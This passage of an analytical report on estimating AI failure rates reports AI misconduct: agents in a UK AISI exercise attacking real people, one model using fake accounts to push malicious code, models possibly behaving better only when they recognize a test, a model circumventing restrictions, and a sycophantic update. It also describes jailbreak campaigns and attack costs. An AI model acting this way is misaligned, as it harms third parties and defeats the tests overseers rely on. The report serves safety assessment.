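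The first row measures an ability that a model may have without using, but it shows what the model could do if it used it. A version of GPT-5.2 that behaved well whenever it identified a test would pass nearly every conventional test, and could still misbehave in about 95% of its real conversations. In the previous table, conventional tests fall in the last two rows, and replayed conversations are close to the first.

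### The UK institute's replays

Mistaken beliefs about testing can also make a model behave worse, as a recent incident shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it found that agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had attacked real people on the internet. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

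UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorized actions against real targets in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model referred to the people it attacked as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes AISI's replay of the incident with simulated tools. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5's session just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications to its summary, and let it continue. The clarifications told Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that it was on the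 real internet.

Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 runs that had all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25. Yet once the summary contained about four clarifications, it usually answered, when they stopped and asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Five of the six other models in this comparison showed the same mismatch between answers and actions, although for some of them it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Asking a model what would be wrong may therefore reveal little about what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

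Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 new cybersecurity scenarios, again with simulated tools, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
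| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

None of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary use. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, which makes an agent more likely to look for another way in. To turn 60% into a frequency, an analyst would need to know how often Mythos 5 ends up in that situation, which the scenarios don't measure.

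The newer Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, had low figures, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it recognized the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterward. The researchers therefore couldn't say with confidence whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

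Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 1% on how often it delivers such code. But if it behaved well in 90% of the runs only because it recognized a test, just 30 runs would be evidence about its ordinary behavior, and the limit would be about 10%.

In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, the model's reasoning correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated. Its 32% rate may therefore exaggerate the danger, since the model may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. But Mythos 5 made similar statements about real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that signs of this belief appear in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated.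 This advice is sensible for deciding whether a model has a problem, but it doesn't specify how far to adjust the rate.

### What realistic replay leaves untested

The best answer to test awareness so far is to make tests that models can't recognize. The replayed ChatGPT conversations came close. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real deployment.

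If a model can't tell a replay from real use, it can't deliberately behave better in the replay. This is a strong reason to expect replay results to carry over to deployment for ordinary misbehavior, such as fabricating facts, because a large sample of everyday conversations gives it many chances to appear. The argument is weaker for misbehavior that depends on a special opportunity, because even a large sample may not include one. UK AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might not catch this.

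Old conversations can't show how a model would use opportunities that didn't exist at the time. If the developer gives the coding agent permission to manage backups for the first time, no earlier session will show what the agent does with that permission. The ChatGPT replays also tested only the next reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but that preliminary result about chat may not hold for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

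Future models could also be better at spotting replays. The similar detection rates for real and replayed conversations come from GPT-5.2. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol said its tool results were fabricated in 24% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 89%. Developers would therefore have to repeat the measurement for every new model. The measures based on written reasoning would also stop working if models learned not to write down their suspicions.

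## How rates change when models and uses change

A measured failure rate describes one version of a system, doing certain tasks for certain users over a certain period. For the invented coding agent, stationarity (the assumption that this rate stays the same) could fail in at least five ways:

| Change | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | The developer retrains the agent | Any value in the calculation may rise or fall |
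| New tools or permissions | The agent can now manage backups | One mistake can destroy both the data and the backup |
| Longer tasks | Sessions grow from 50 commands to 500 | At 1 bad command in 500,000, the rate per session rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| New users | Database maintenance grows from 1% to 3% of sessions | If 1% of those sessions go wrong, the overall rate triples |
| Changed safeguards | The developer loosens the permission check so that it interrupts users less, and it now misses 3 destructive commands in 10 instead of 1 | Serious losses triple, although the agent attempts no more destructive actions than before |

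An analyst can correct for some of these changes. The failure rate per command may stay the same when tasks get longer, and the rate per maintenance session may stay the same when the users change. A developer who had recorded those rates could calculate the new overall rate without waiting for new failures. This doesn't work if the new users include people who want the agent to fail, since they learn from each attempt. No such rate carries over to a new model. Replaying old conversations with the new model can forecast its more common failures, but the developer has to start collecting evidence again for the rare ones.

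### Evidence that expires after three months

Suppose the developer replaces the model every three months, and each version runs 2.5 million sessions. If a version causes no serious loss in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 2.5 million, or about 1 in 830,000 sessions. The developer can claim this limit only on the version's last day. The estimate from multiplying the safeguards' failure rates was 1 in a billion, about 1,200 times lower.

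The limit looks even weaker as an annual rate, because a quarter without losses can't rule out a rate of three per quarter, or 12 per year. If more customers doubled the agent's use, the limit per session would halve, but the agent would run twice as many sessions, so the limit would still be 12 losses a year. The annual limit depends only on how long each version stays in use. To support a limit of one loss a year, the developer would have to run the same version for three years without a loss.

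Common failures are much less affected. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, each version performs about 250 destructive actions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12%.

### Noticing that a rate has changed

If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k is

e^(−μ) × μᵏ ÷ k!

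Suppose some kind of failure has averaged three cases a quarter, and a new version produces seven in one quarter. If μ were still 3, the chance of seven or more would be about 3%, so the rate has probably risen. But an alarm set at seven would miss most real increases. If the rate had doubled to six a quarter, seven or more cases would occur only 39% of the time.

A better alarm needs more events. To catch 90% of doublings, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the developer has to watch for long enough to expect 12.4 events at the old rate, and raise the alarm at 19. For the coding agent, that takes:

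| Event | Expected per year | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destructive action | 1,000 | 4.5 days |
| Destructive action that gets past the permission check | 100 | 45 days |
| Destructive action that also gets past the monitor | 1 | 12 years |
| Serious loss | 0.01 | 1,240 years |

With a new model every three months, only the first two rows are any use.

These times are a best case because they assume that the developer knows the old rate exactly. If the developer estimates the old rate from a period of the same length, the two periods together need about 75 events, roughly 25 before the doubling and 50 after it, which takes about twice as long. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. Testing every 4.5 days means about 80 tests a year, and with a 5% false-alarm rate, about four of them will raise an alarm when the rate hasn't changed. Real failures often come in clusters, as they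 did in the August study of coding agents, so counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts and the alarm threshold has to be higher.

### Two changes that the tests missed

An update can change how often a model misbehaves without any release test detecting it, if none of the tests measures that misbehavior. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Two days after the release, OpenAI could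 see that something was wrong, and on April 28 it began restoring the earlier version.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Measuring several small changes separately therefore doesn't show how the new version will behave. OpenAI concluded that no launch should be considered small.

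The second case involves longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior, which appeared only once staff began using the model. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. By the time it published the account, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

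A more persistent model can have a higher failure rate even if it is no better at any single attempt. Suppose each attempt to get around a restriction has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A model that stops after one attempt gets around the restriction in 0.1% of the sessions where it meets one, while a model that makes 100 attempts does so in 9.5% of them. If the second model replaced the first, a developer who kept using the old rate would underestimate the new one by a factor of 95.

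OpenAI says that limited, monitored use revealed the problem before more people had access. How much a limited release helps depends on how the developer detects failures. If the monitoring system raises an alarm at the 19th failure, there will be 19 failures whether the release is fast or slow. But if people need two days to recognize a problem, as with the sycophantic update, releasing to 1% of users cuts the number affected in those two days by 99%. OpenAI did try that update on a small group first, but the measures it used were poor at revealing sycophancy.

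### How much old evidence may count

The strictest rule gives a new version no credit for an old version's record. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the international standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think one could reasonably call this rule "too Draconian". Small changes can ruin a system's reliability, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant. The opposite extreme is to pool the records of all versions. If four versions of the coding agent had no serious losses in 10 million sessions combined, the pooled record would support an upper limit of 1 serious loss in 3.3 million sessions, but only if all four had the same failure rate.

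Bayesian statistics lets an assessor start with a belief based on the old version and update it with tests of the new one. The usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more detail than anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend. Many sets of beliefs will fit those statements, and the method reports the worst result that any of them gives after the tests.

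Suppose the assessor is willing to say only this: "I am 90% sure that the new agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000." The worst beliefs that fit this statement put the whole 90% on exactly 1 in 100,000. They put the other 10% on a single higher rate, high enough to do damage but low enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests. After n sessions without a failure, the expected failure rate is then at most about

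1/100,000 + 0.04/n

With 30,000 clean sessions, this is about 1 in 88,000. More testing would bring it closer to 1 in 100,000 but never below, because the assessor has said nothing about how likely the lower rates are.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the method to an old system and a replacement thought to be better. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 0.11, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that it always fails. Ten tests without a failure reduce this to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104. Again, more tests can't bring it below a limit, here 0.001, unless the assessor has grounds for thinking that the old system may fail much less often than once in 1,000 demands.

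An assessor who is certain that the new system is better might think it cautious to start from the beliefs about the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is actually optimistic. Suppose the old coding agent's failure rate was equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000. Retraining leaves a good agent unchanged and improves a bad one to 1 in 10,000, so the new agent is certainly no worse. It then passes 10,000 test sessions without a failure:

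| Starting belief | Chance that the bad agent passes | Expected failure rate after the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old agent's rates (1 in a million or 1 in 1,000) | 0.005% | 1 in 960,000 |
| New agent's true possibilities (1 in a million or 1 in 10,000) | 37% | 1 in 36,000 |

The old bad agent would almost certainly have failed the tests, so an assessor who starts from the old rates takes a clean result to mean that the agent is good. But the improved bad agent has a fair chance of passing, so a clean result is much weaker evidence of that. Starting from the old rates makes the expected rate about 27 times too low. The error is smaller in one of Littlewood and colleagues' own examples, reaching a factor of about 3 after 100,000 clean tests.

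The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which tracks the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5. They wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no harder on it, and the first Ariane 5 flight failed in 1996.

### Which claims of improvement help

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate how much a long, clean record of an old system can raise confidence in a changed one. They assume that the assessor's confidence that the change didn't make the failure rate worse is the same whatever the old rate was. The old record can then raise confidence in the new system to that level but no further. If the assessor is 90% sure that the change did no harm, even a billion clean sessions of the old version can't justify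 more than 90% confidence in the new one.

The remaining evidence has to come from tests of the new version. Suppose the developer needs 99% confidence that the agent fails in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions. The assessor gives the new version a 50% chance of having reached its design goal of 1 in a million, and is 90% sure that the change did not make the agent less reliable. By the paper's formula, a very long record of the old version running without failures reduces the number of failure-free sessions required from about 511,000 to about 266,000. At 10 million sessions a year, this shortens testing by about nine days.

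More failure-free operation of an old system does not always raise confidence in its replacement. An assessor may know only that systems built by the new method are better than systems built by the old method 90% of the time. In one example, failure-free operation of the old system at first raises confidence in the new one, but after about 500 million demands without a failure, further failure-free operation lowers it. Such a long record suggests that this particular old system was exceptionally good, which makes it more likely that the new system is one of the 10% that are worse.

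For AI, this suggests treating safeguards and models differently. If a developer adds an independent monitor to an unchanged agent, the new system should fail only where the old one did, so its failure rate should be no higher, whatever the old rate was. Salako and colleagues give an added safety monitor as an example that supports the stronger claim. The weaker claim usually fits a new model better, because a new model is more like a new product made by an improved method. Often even the weaker claim can't be supported. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that engineers may change a vehicle to improve its performance without making it safer, and the same is true of changes to AI models.

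Confidence that a change does no harm should come from the record of similar changes. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value for bug fixes, which succeed more often than they do damage. AI developers have short records. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the sycophantic update was among them, OpenAI had to reverse one in five, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share of updates that need reversing runs from 0.5% to 72%.

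### What driverless cars can and can't show

Driverless cars also run on software that changes often, and their developers have already had to show that serious failures are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated how much driving this would take. The US death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

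Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now come close to the first distance. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
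| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three events are too few to measure a rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 is far below 58, so the data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

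The company made these comparisons itself, although the underlying crash reports are public. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, published an independent estimate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

Waymo's rates combine every software release since the service began. Waymo gives the usual reason, that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. Recent releases count for more because the fleet has grown, but a dangerous new release would still hardly change the average at first.

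A separate count for each release would reveal some problems quickly. According to Waymo, its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. A release only as safe as human drivers would be in about 15 injury crashes a week instead of 3, which would be obvious within days. But with the same alarm as for the coding agent, it would take nearly five weeks to detect a doubling of Waymo's own injury rate and more than five years to detect a doubling of its serious-injury rate.

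Waymo therefore tests each new version against set criteria before approving it, as part of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. Approval doesn't rely on crash counts, which serve as a later check on the process. Strictly, a forecast for the next release assumes that the approval process will keep working as well as it has so far, not that the software will stay the same. An AI developer could make the same kind of argument, but it would need a long series of releases approved by the same process, with reliable counts of what happened after each one.

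Another advantage of the cars is that they operate in a limited area. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so moving to a new city can change the risk a great deal. Waymo decides when to enter a new city and can count crashes in each one separately. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its current cities gets much snow, so the published rates are weak evidence about the risk in either setting. There is also little evidence at first about a new city. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15% of the time.

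Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, define the conditions even more narrowly. Their example of a suitable dataset covers one software version at intersections with traffic signals, in a city, on dry days, at 10 to 15 meters per second. They warn that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the driving environment.

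A coding agent has no natural boundary of this kind, because users can bring it any code and any task. Its developer could create one, for example by counting only sessions of less than an hour, with one model version and no permission to change live databases. Sessions outside that boundary would need their own evidence. But dividing sessions this way makes each group smaller. If this group contained a tenth of the agent's sessions, three months without an incident would support a limit of only 1 in 83,000.

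## When someone is trying to cause the failure

A failure rate under ordinary use is an average over whatever people ask. Someone who wants the hypothetical coding agent to destroy another person's database will look for an input that makes it fail, and will reuse that input once it works. An agent that takes a destructive action in 1 of 10,000 ordinary sessions could do so in nearly all of the attacker's sessions. The forecasts of worst-query risk described earlier don't cover this case, because they assume that new queries come at random from the same source as the test queries.

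### Repeated attempts

The simplest attacker learns nothing and just keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 10,000, the attacker has a 1% chance of success after 100 attempts, 9.5% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. Software makes this many attempts practical. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute sent thousands of automated prompts to one AI system before it gave them dangerous instructions that it had at first refused to give.

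The formula also implies that a safety improvement can make a large difference against someone who tries once but only briefly delay a persistent attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for forbidden hacking help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The failure rate fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 2.4 attempts against Sol and 12 against Astra, and the extra attempts would take only a few minutes. OpenAI also uses classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests) and looks for abusive accounts, so these figures don't give the chance of getting past all its defenses.

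Attempts are rarely independent, and sometimes this helps the defender. In July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to its model Claude Fable 5 that blocks one reported jailbreak "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). A block rate of exactly 99% could mean that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, in which case an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also mean that the classifier always misses the same 1% of requests and always blocks the rest, in which case an attacker who needs one particular answer has a 1% chance however often they repeat the request.

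### Attackers learn, share and choose

More often, the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, so 40 different guesses open it only 0.4% of the time. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, 40 guesses are always enough, because the attacker can find each digit separately. A model's replies can give an attacker the same kind of feedback.

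FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested the safeguards of four leading models with a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack. It looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks. Its main results assume a low-effort attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that expertise in learning from earlier attempts increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

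Attackers also share what they find. Suppose ten people attack the coding agent each year, and each has a 1% chance of finding a way in. If they work alone, the developer should expect 0.1 successful attackers a year. If the first to succeed tells the others, the chance that anyone succeeds is still about 10%, but all ten then get in, so the expected number rises to about 1 a year. Most years would still pass without a successful attack, so one such year would be weak evidence of safety. Sharing is common. FAR.AI reports that some of its successful attacks used components from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about 15 minutes.

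An attacker who can use any of several models needs only one of them to fail. Suppose the chances of breaking four models are 1%, 1%, 50% and 80%, independently. The chance of breaking at least one is 90.2%. Halving the chances for the two best-defended models lowers this to 90.1%. FAR.AI found a spread at least this wide. Its toolkit could break Grok 4.5 for $58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with the toolkit, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

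The weakest model matters less to someone who needs an ability that only the most capable model has, or who wants to attack a particular company's database through the agent it uses. Someone attacking the database can't switch to another developer's agent, but may be able to choose the customer who has given the agent the most permissions.

### The parts of a yearly frequency

For ordinary failures, frequency was exposure multiplied by failure rate per use. For attacks, it has three factors:

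successful attacks per year = attackers × campaigns per attacker × chance that a campaign succeeds

A campaign is a series of related attempts by one attacker. The last factor depends on effort, so an analyst has to calculate the product separately for each group of attackers and add the results. Here are some invented values for the coding agent:

| Group | Attackers per year | Campaigns each | Hours per campaign | Chance of success | Successes per year |
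| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual | 1,000 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Persistent | 50 | 2 | 10 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Expert | 1 | 3 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The total is 4.5 successful attacks a year. If there are ten experts instead of one, it rises to 18.

The chance of success is the easiest factor to measure, because the developer can pay people to attack the agent for a set number of hours. The developer's records show some of the campaigns, but they leave out those that nobody noticed, which are more likely to have succeeded. One person with five accounts may also look like five people. Testing the agent can't reveal the number of attackers, so analysts usually ask experts to estimate it.

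The factors also affect one another. If word spreads that the agent has become easier to break, more people will try. A change that doubles both the number of persistent attackers and their chance of success quadruples that group's successes, from 2 a year to 8. A developer who updated only the chance of success would predict 4.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts argued about this problem long before AI developers faced it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies and their contractors set priorities for protecting infrastructure with a product much like the one above:

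risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for the risk of an attack multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage it then does). Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula can give mistaken estimates and can't show how best to divide a defensive budget, partly because it ignores correlations between its factors.

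That error can be large. Suppose the coding agent's permission check is broken on half of all days, and an attacker tries on half of all days. Threat and vulnerability each average one half, so multiplying them gives a successful attack on 25% of days. With the same averages, the true figure is 50% if the attacker can tell when the check is broken and tries only then, and zero if all the attempts happen to fall on the other days.

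Cox proposed modeling the attacker's choice instead of assigning it a probability. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then picks the defense for which that response does the least damage.

The same year, a National Research Council committee reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results, and that the probability models were far more detailed than the data could support. The committee also questioned how DHS had modeled terrorists' behavior and collected alternatives. DHS objected that some of the committee's points went beyond a review of methods because they concerned the scope of the assessments, which the President had set.

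In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that every probability, whether of an earthquake or an attack, depends on what the analyst currently knows. Their position also makes good practical sense, because a defender has to divide a limited budget, and any division implies a view about which attacks matter most. Stating the probabilities at least lets other people check that view.

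Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can read the assessment and act on it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. That leaves the third, so the two attacks that the experts ranked most likely have no chance of happening. A different attacker might be unsure what will work and copy the experts' top choice. That choice would then prove correct even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

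Their main example works even if the assessment stays secret. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional assessment predicts plan B, the better bet, and recommends putting the whole budget there. But the attacker may be able to investigate the plans first. From Brown and Cox's numbers, the expected deaths are:

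| What the attacker can find out | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, the attacker has a 40% chance of discovering that B would fail and switching to A, which then works 30% of the time against an undefended target. In the third, the attacker prefers A if both would work. The conventional recommendation is right only in the first row. Brown and Cox recommend defending against both plans, which limits the worst case for a defender who doesn't know which row applies.

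Ezell later objected that small examples don't show that these methods would work for a full terrorism assessment. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both points are fair. The example shows that a defender can't safely treat an attacker's choice as a fixed probability, but it still uses probabilities throughout and requires the defender to know what the attacker might learn. An AI developer can likewise calculate the risk under several assumptions about attackers and choose safeguards that do reasonably well under all of them.

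### Adding attacks to layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical plants now face attackers too, because computers control their equipment. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) extends layer-of-protection analysis to cover attacks. It treats a successful attack on the plant's control system as another initiating event, with its own yearly frequency. It also accounts for the possibility that the control system and the automatic shutdown system fail together. The two are physically separate but exchange data, so an attacker who takes over the first may be able to reach the second.

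Their example is a reactor that can overflow, with a target of at most one such accident in a million years. The results for the shutdown system are:

| Assumption about attacks | Highest failure probability allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore attacks | 1 in 113 |
| Attackers can disable the control system but never the shutdown system | 1 in 117 |
| Attackers can disable the shutdown system directly (probability 0.003) or through the control system (0.0426) | 1 in 500 |

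A designer who ignored attacks could therefore install a shutdown system more than four times as likely to fail as it should be. The result is also very sensitive to the attack probabilities. When Tantawy and colleagues raised the first from 0.003 to 0.004 and lowered the second from 0.0426 to 0.03, the allowed failure probability fell below 1 in 640. If direct attacks succeed more than about 0.67% of the time, even equipment that never breaks down can't meet the target.

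The attack values have much weaker support than the equipment values. Tantawy and colleagues estimated the chance of each step in an attack on the control system from their own attempts to break in and from a public database of software flaws, and they present the results as an illustration. They assumed one attack on the control system per century. They suggest that a company could estimate the number of insider attacks from the number of employees with access, but they accept that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of outside attacks, which also changes over time. They recommend trying different values to see how much the answer changes. They also assume that the attacker can't affect the remaining layers, such as the wall around the tank, and that the design doesn't affect the attack rate.

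The same extension would change the coding agent's estimate more than the reactor's. In the estimate, accidents cause 1,000 destructive actions and 0.01 serious losses a year. Suppose one capable attacker a year has a 50% chance of getting a destructive command past both the permission check and the monitor, and then a 10% chance of defeating the backup. That adds 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 serious losses a year, five times as many as accidents cause.

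### Measuring the effort to break a safeguard

Since nobody can count the attackers, testers increasingly report how much work it takes to break a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. With the jailbreaks, each system answered forbidden questions roughly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. By the time of the report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

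A ratio of two single measurements is very uncertain. If an expert had the same chance of success in every hour, one success after 7 hours would give a 95% confidence interval of 2 to about 280 hours for the average time to success. The interval for the ratio would run from just above 1 to about 1,600. How the expert succeeded is better evidence of improvement than the ratio. A publicly known weakness was enough to defeat the first system, while the second required a new attack.

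The effort needed to break a model's safeguards also depends heavily on the kind of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The Star reported in May 2026 that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A developer who reports a single time for a model will probably choose the one for its best-defended subject.

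Public competitions provide many more attackers than a government team can. The AI Security Institute used attacks from one such event, the Agent Security Challenge, to compare models' resistance with their scores on a difficult science test. Differences in scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. The institute attributes improvements in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defenses. But the comparison used the average success rate of a selected set of attacks, which doesn't give the chance that a new attacker will succeed.

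One advantage of FAR.AI's dollar figures is that every model faced the same toolkit under the same conditions. But they measure how hard an attack is to find with that toolkit, so they aren't directly comparable with hours of expert work. An expert might find a cheaper attack, and a beginner without the toolkit might never find any.

All these measures depend on what counts as a break. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find the jailbreak.

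A score on this scale can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

### Thousands of hours without a success

Anthropic said in June 2026 that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Suppose the total was 3,000 hours, and every hour had the same independent chance of success. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper confidence limit of one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, an attacker who works for 100 hours has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is 63% with ten such attackers and 95% with thirty.

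The assumption of a constant chance per hour is hard to defend, because attackers learn. If 100 testers worked for 30 hours each, their results are weak evidence of what one person could do by spending 1,000 hours on one idea. The results are also less informative if the testers lacked the skills, tools or access that real attackers would have. One useful check is to have the same team attack a system known to be weak. If the team fails there too, its failure against the new system is little evidence that the new system is secure.

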